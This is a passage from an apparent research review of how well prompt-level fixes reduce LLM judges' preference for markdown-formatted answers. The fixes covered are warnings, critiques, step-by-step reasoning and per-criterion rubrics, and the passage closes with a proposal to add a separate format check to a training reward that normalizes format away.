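The instruction didn't help any of the three judges. The losses were two to four verdicts out of 500, so they are probably noise. A similar warning about fake citations raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, which shows that warnings can work when there is a large bias to remove. These judges made few mistakes on the formatted solutions even without the warning, and the standard prompt already included an instruction to focus on correctness and avoid bias. We can therefore infer little about pairs with equal content, where the preference for markdown is far stronger. Running Soumik's pairs with and without such an instruction would be an easy test, but nobody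 appears to have published one.

The critique raised accuracy, by 22 verdicts for Gemma, but it takes three calls instead of one. Part of the gain may come from better mathematics, because the standard prompt forbids any explanation, while the critique has the judge reason step by step, which gives it another chance to find the wrong calculation. When a separate model wrote the critique, all three judges became less accurate, and Gemma fell to 88.6%. That model was the bias detector from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, by Yang, Bao and colleagues. Yin and colleagues used it although it had learned to recognize the effects of length, order, popularity and tone but not of formatting.

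### Reasoning before the verdict

Soumik's short prompt already asked for a reason. A prompt that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered the signed bias score for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. If Gemini declared no ties, its scores mean that it chose markdown 88% of the time with the short prompt and 80% with the longer one. Each judge saw only fifty questions, so either drop could be partly due to chance. Both judges still favored markdown much more than the two human annotators, whose choices correspond to a score of about 0.13.

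Adding reasoning also made some judges favor longer answers. On pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, GPT-4o's preference for the longer one rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06. A tester who adds reasoning to reduce another bias should therefore measure length bias too.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found the opposite for length. They tested small Qwen 3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, but did not test formatting. When a teacher model padded the wrong answer, the 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. The results could disagree because reasoning could uncover the mistakes in these padded answers, whereas Soumik's had none. If so, reasoning should also help more against formatting when the formatted answer is worse than when the two answers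 are equally good.

Reasoning needs no extra calls, but it makes the judge write more. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task that Jayarao and colleagues tested, reasoning took 1.3 to 2.9 times as much computation.

### Grading criterion by criterion

There is little evidence so far that splitting a verdict into criteria keeps a tidy layout from influencing the accuracy score. Soumik had judges score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before naming a winner. Agreement with human labels on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. On LLMBar, it changed by at most two points for four judges and fell by eight for Llama 3.3 70B.

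When Soumik combined the criteria with step-by-step reasoning and judged in both orders, the markdown scores were 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.73 for Claude, so the improvement from reasoning alone had disappeared. Judging in both orders barely affects these scores, so the criteria are the likelier cause, perhaps because scoring clarity drew the judges' attention to the layout. This was also a weak form of separation, because the judges gave all the scores in one reply and could ignore them when choosing a winner.

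Jayarao and colleagues wrote a different rubric for each part of RewardBench. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the rubrics raised accuracy on safety questions from 84.2% to 95.3%, a larger gain than reasoning produced, but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 95.1% to 93.2%. Safety verdicts depend on a policy that a rubric can spell out. Neither study tested whether a separate call for each criterion keeps markdown from affecting the accuracy score.

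### A reward that cannot see format

When the grader supplies a training reward, normalization also stops that reward from changing how often the model uses a format. Under the standard training objective, the odds of one answer over another change only if their rewards differ, and two answers that differ only in format earn the same reward if the normalizer makes them identical. A model that used bullets for 10% of the versions of some content before training would still use them for 10% afterward. The reward no longer encourages bullets, but it also doesn't correct a model that starts out formatting too much.

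Formatting can still increase indirectly if the reward favors detailed answers and the model tends to write those with bullets, which may have happened in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The grader also can't penalize markup mistakes that normalization removes. For example, an unclosed code block can ruin the display of everything after it, but the grader won't see the mistake if the normalizer strips backticks.

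A developer who cares about format therefore has to reward it separately:

$$R(y) = r(N(y)) + w\,g(y)$$

Here $r$ grades the normalized content, $g$ checks the original answer's format, and $w$ sets the weight. *MDEval* offers one possible $g$, in which a strong model rewrites the answer in markdown and the answer scores close to 1 if its structure needed few changes. Used as a reward, this would push the model being trained toward markdown even for a condolence letter, because the rewritten version always has it.

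A pass-or-fail format check is safer than a criterion that keeps rewarding additional structure, because even a small weight can have a strong effect in training methods that rescale rewards within a group of answers. The check could require that any table the user asked for is present, that code is in code blocks, that the markup displays correctly, and that a short conversational reply has no headings. Once every answer in the group passes, the format term is the same for all of them and stops influencing what the model learns.
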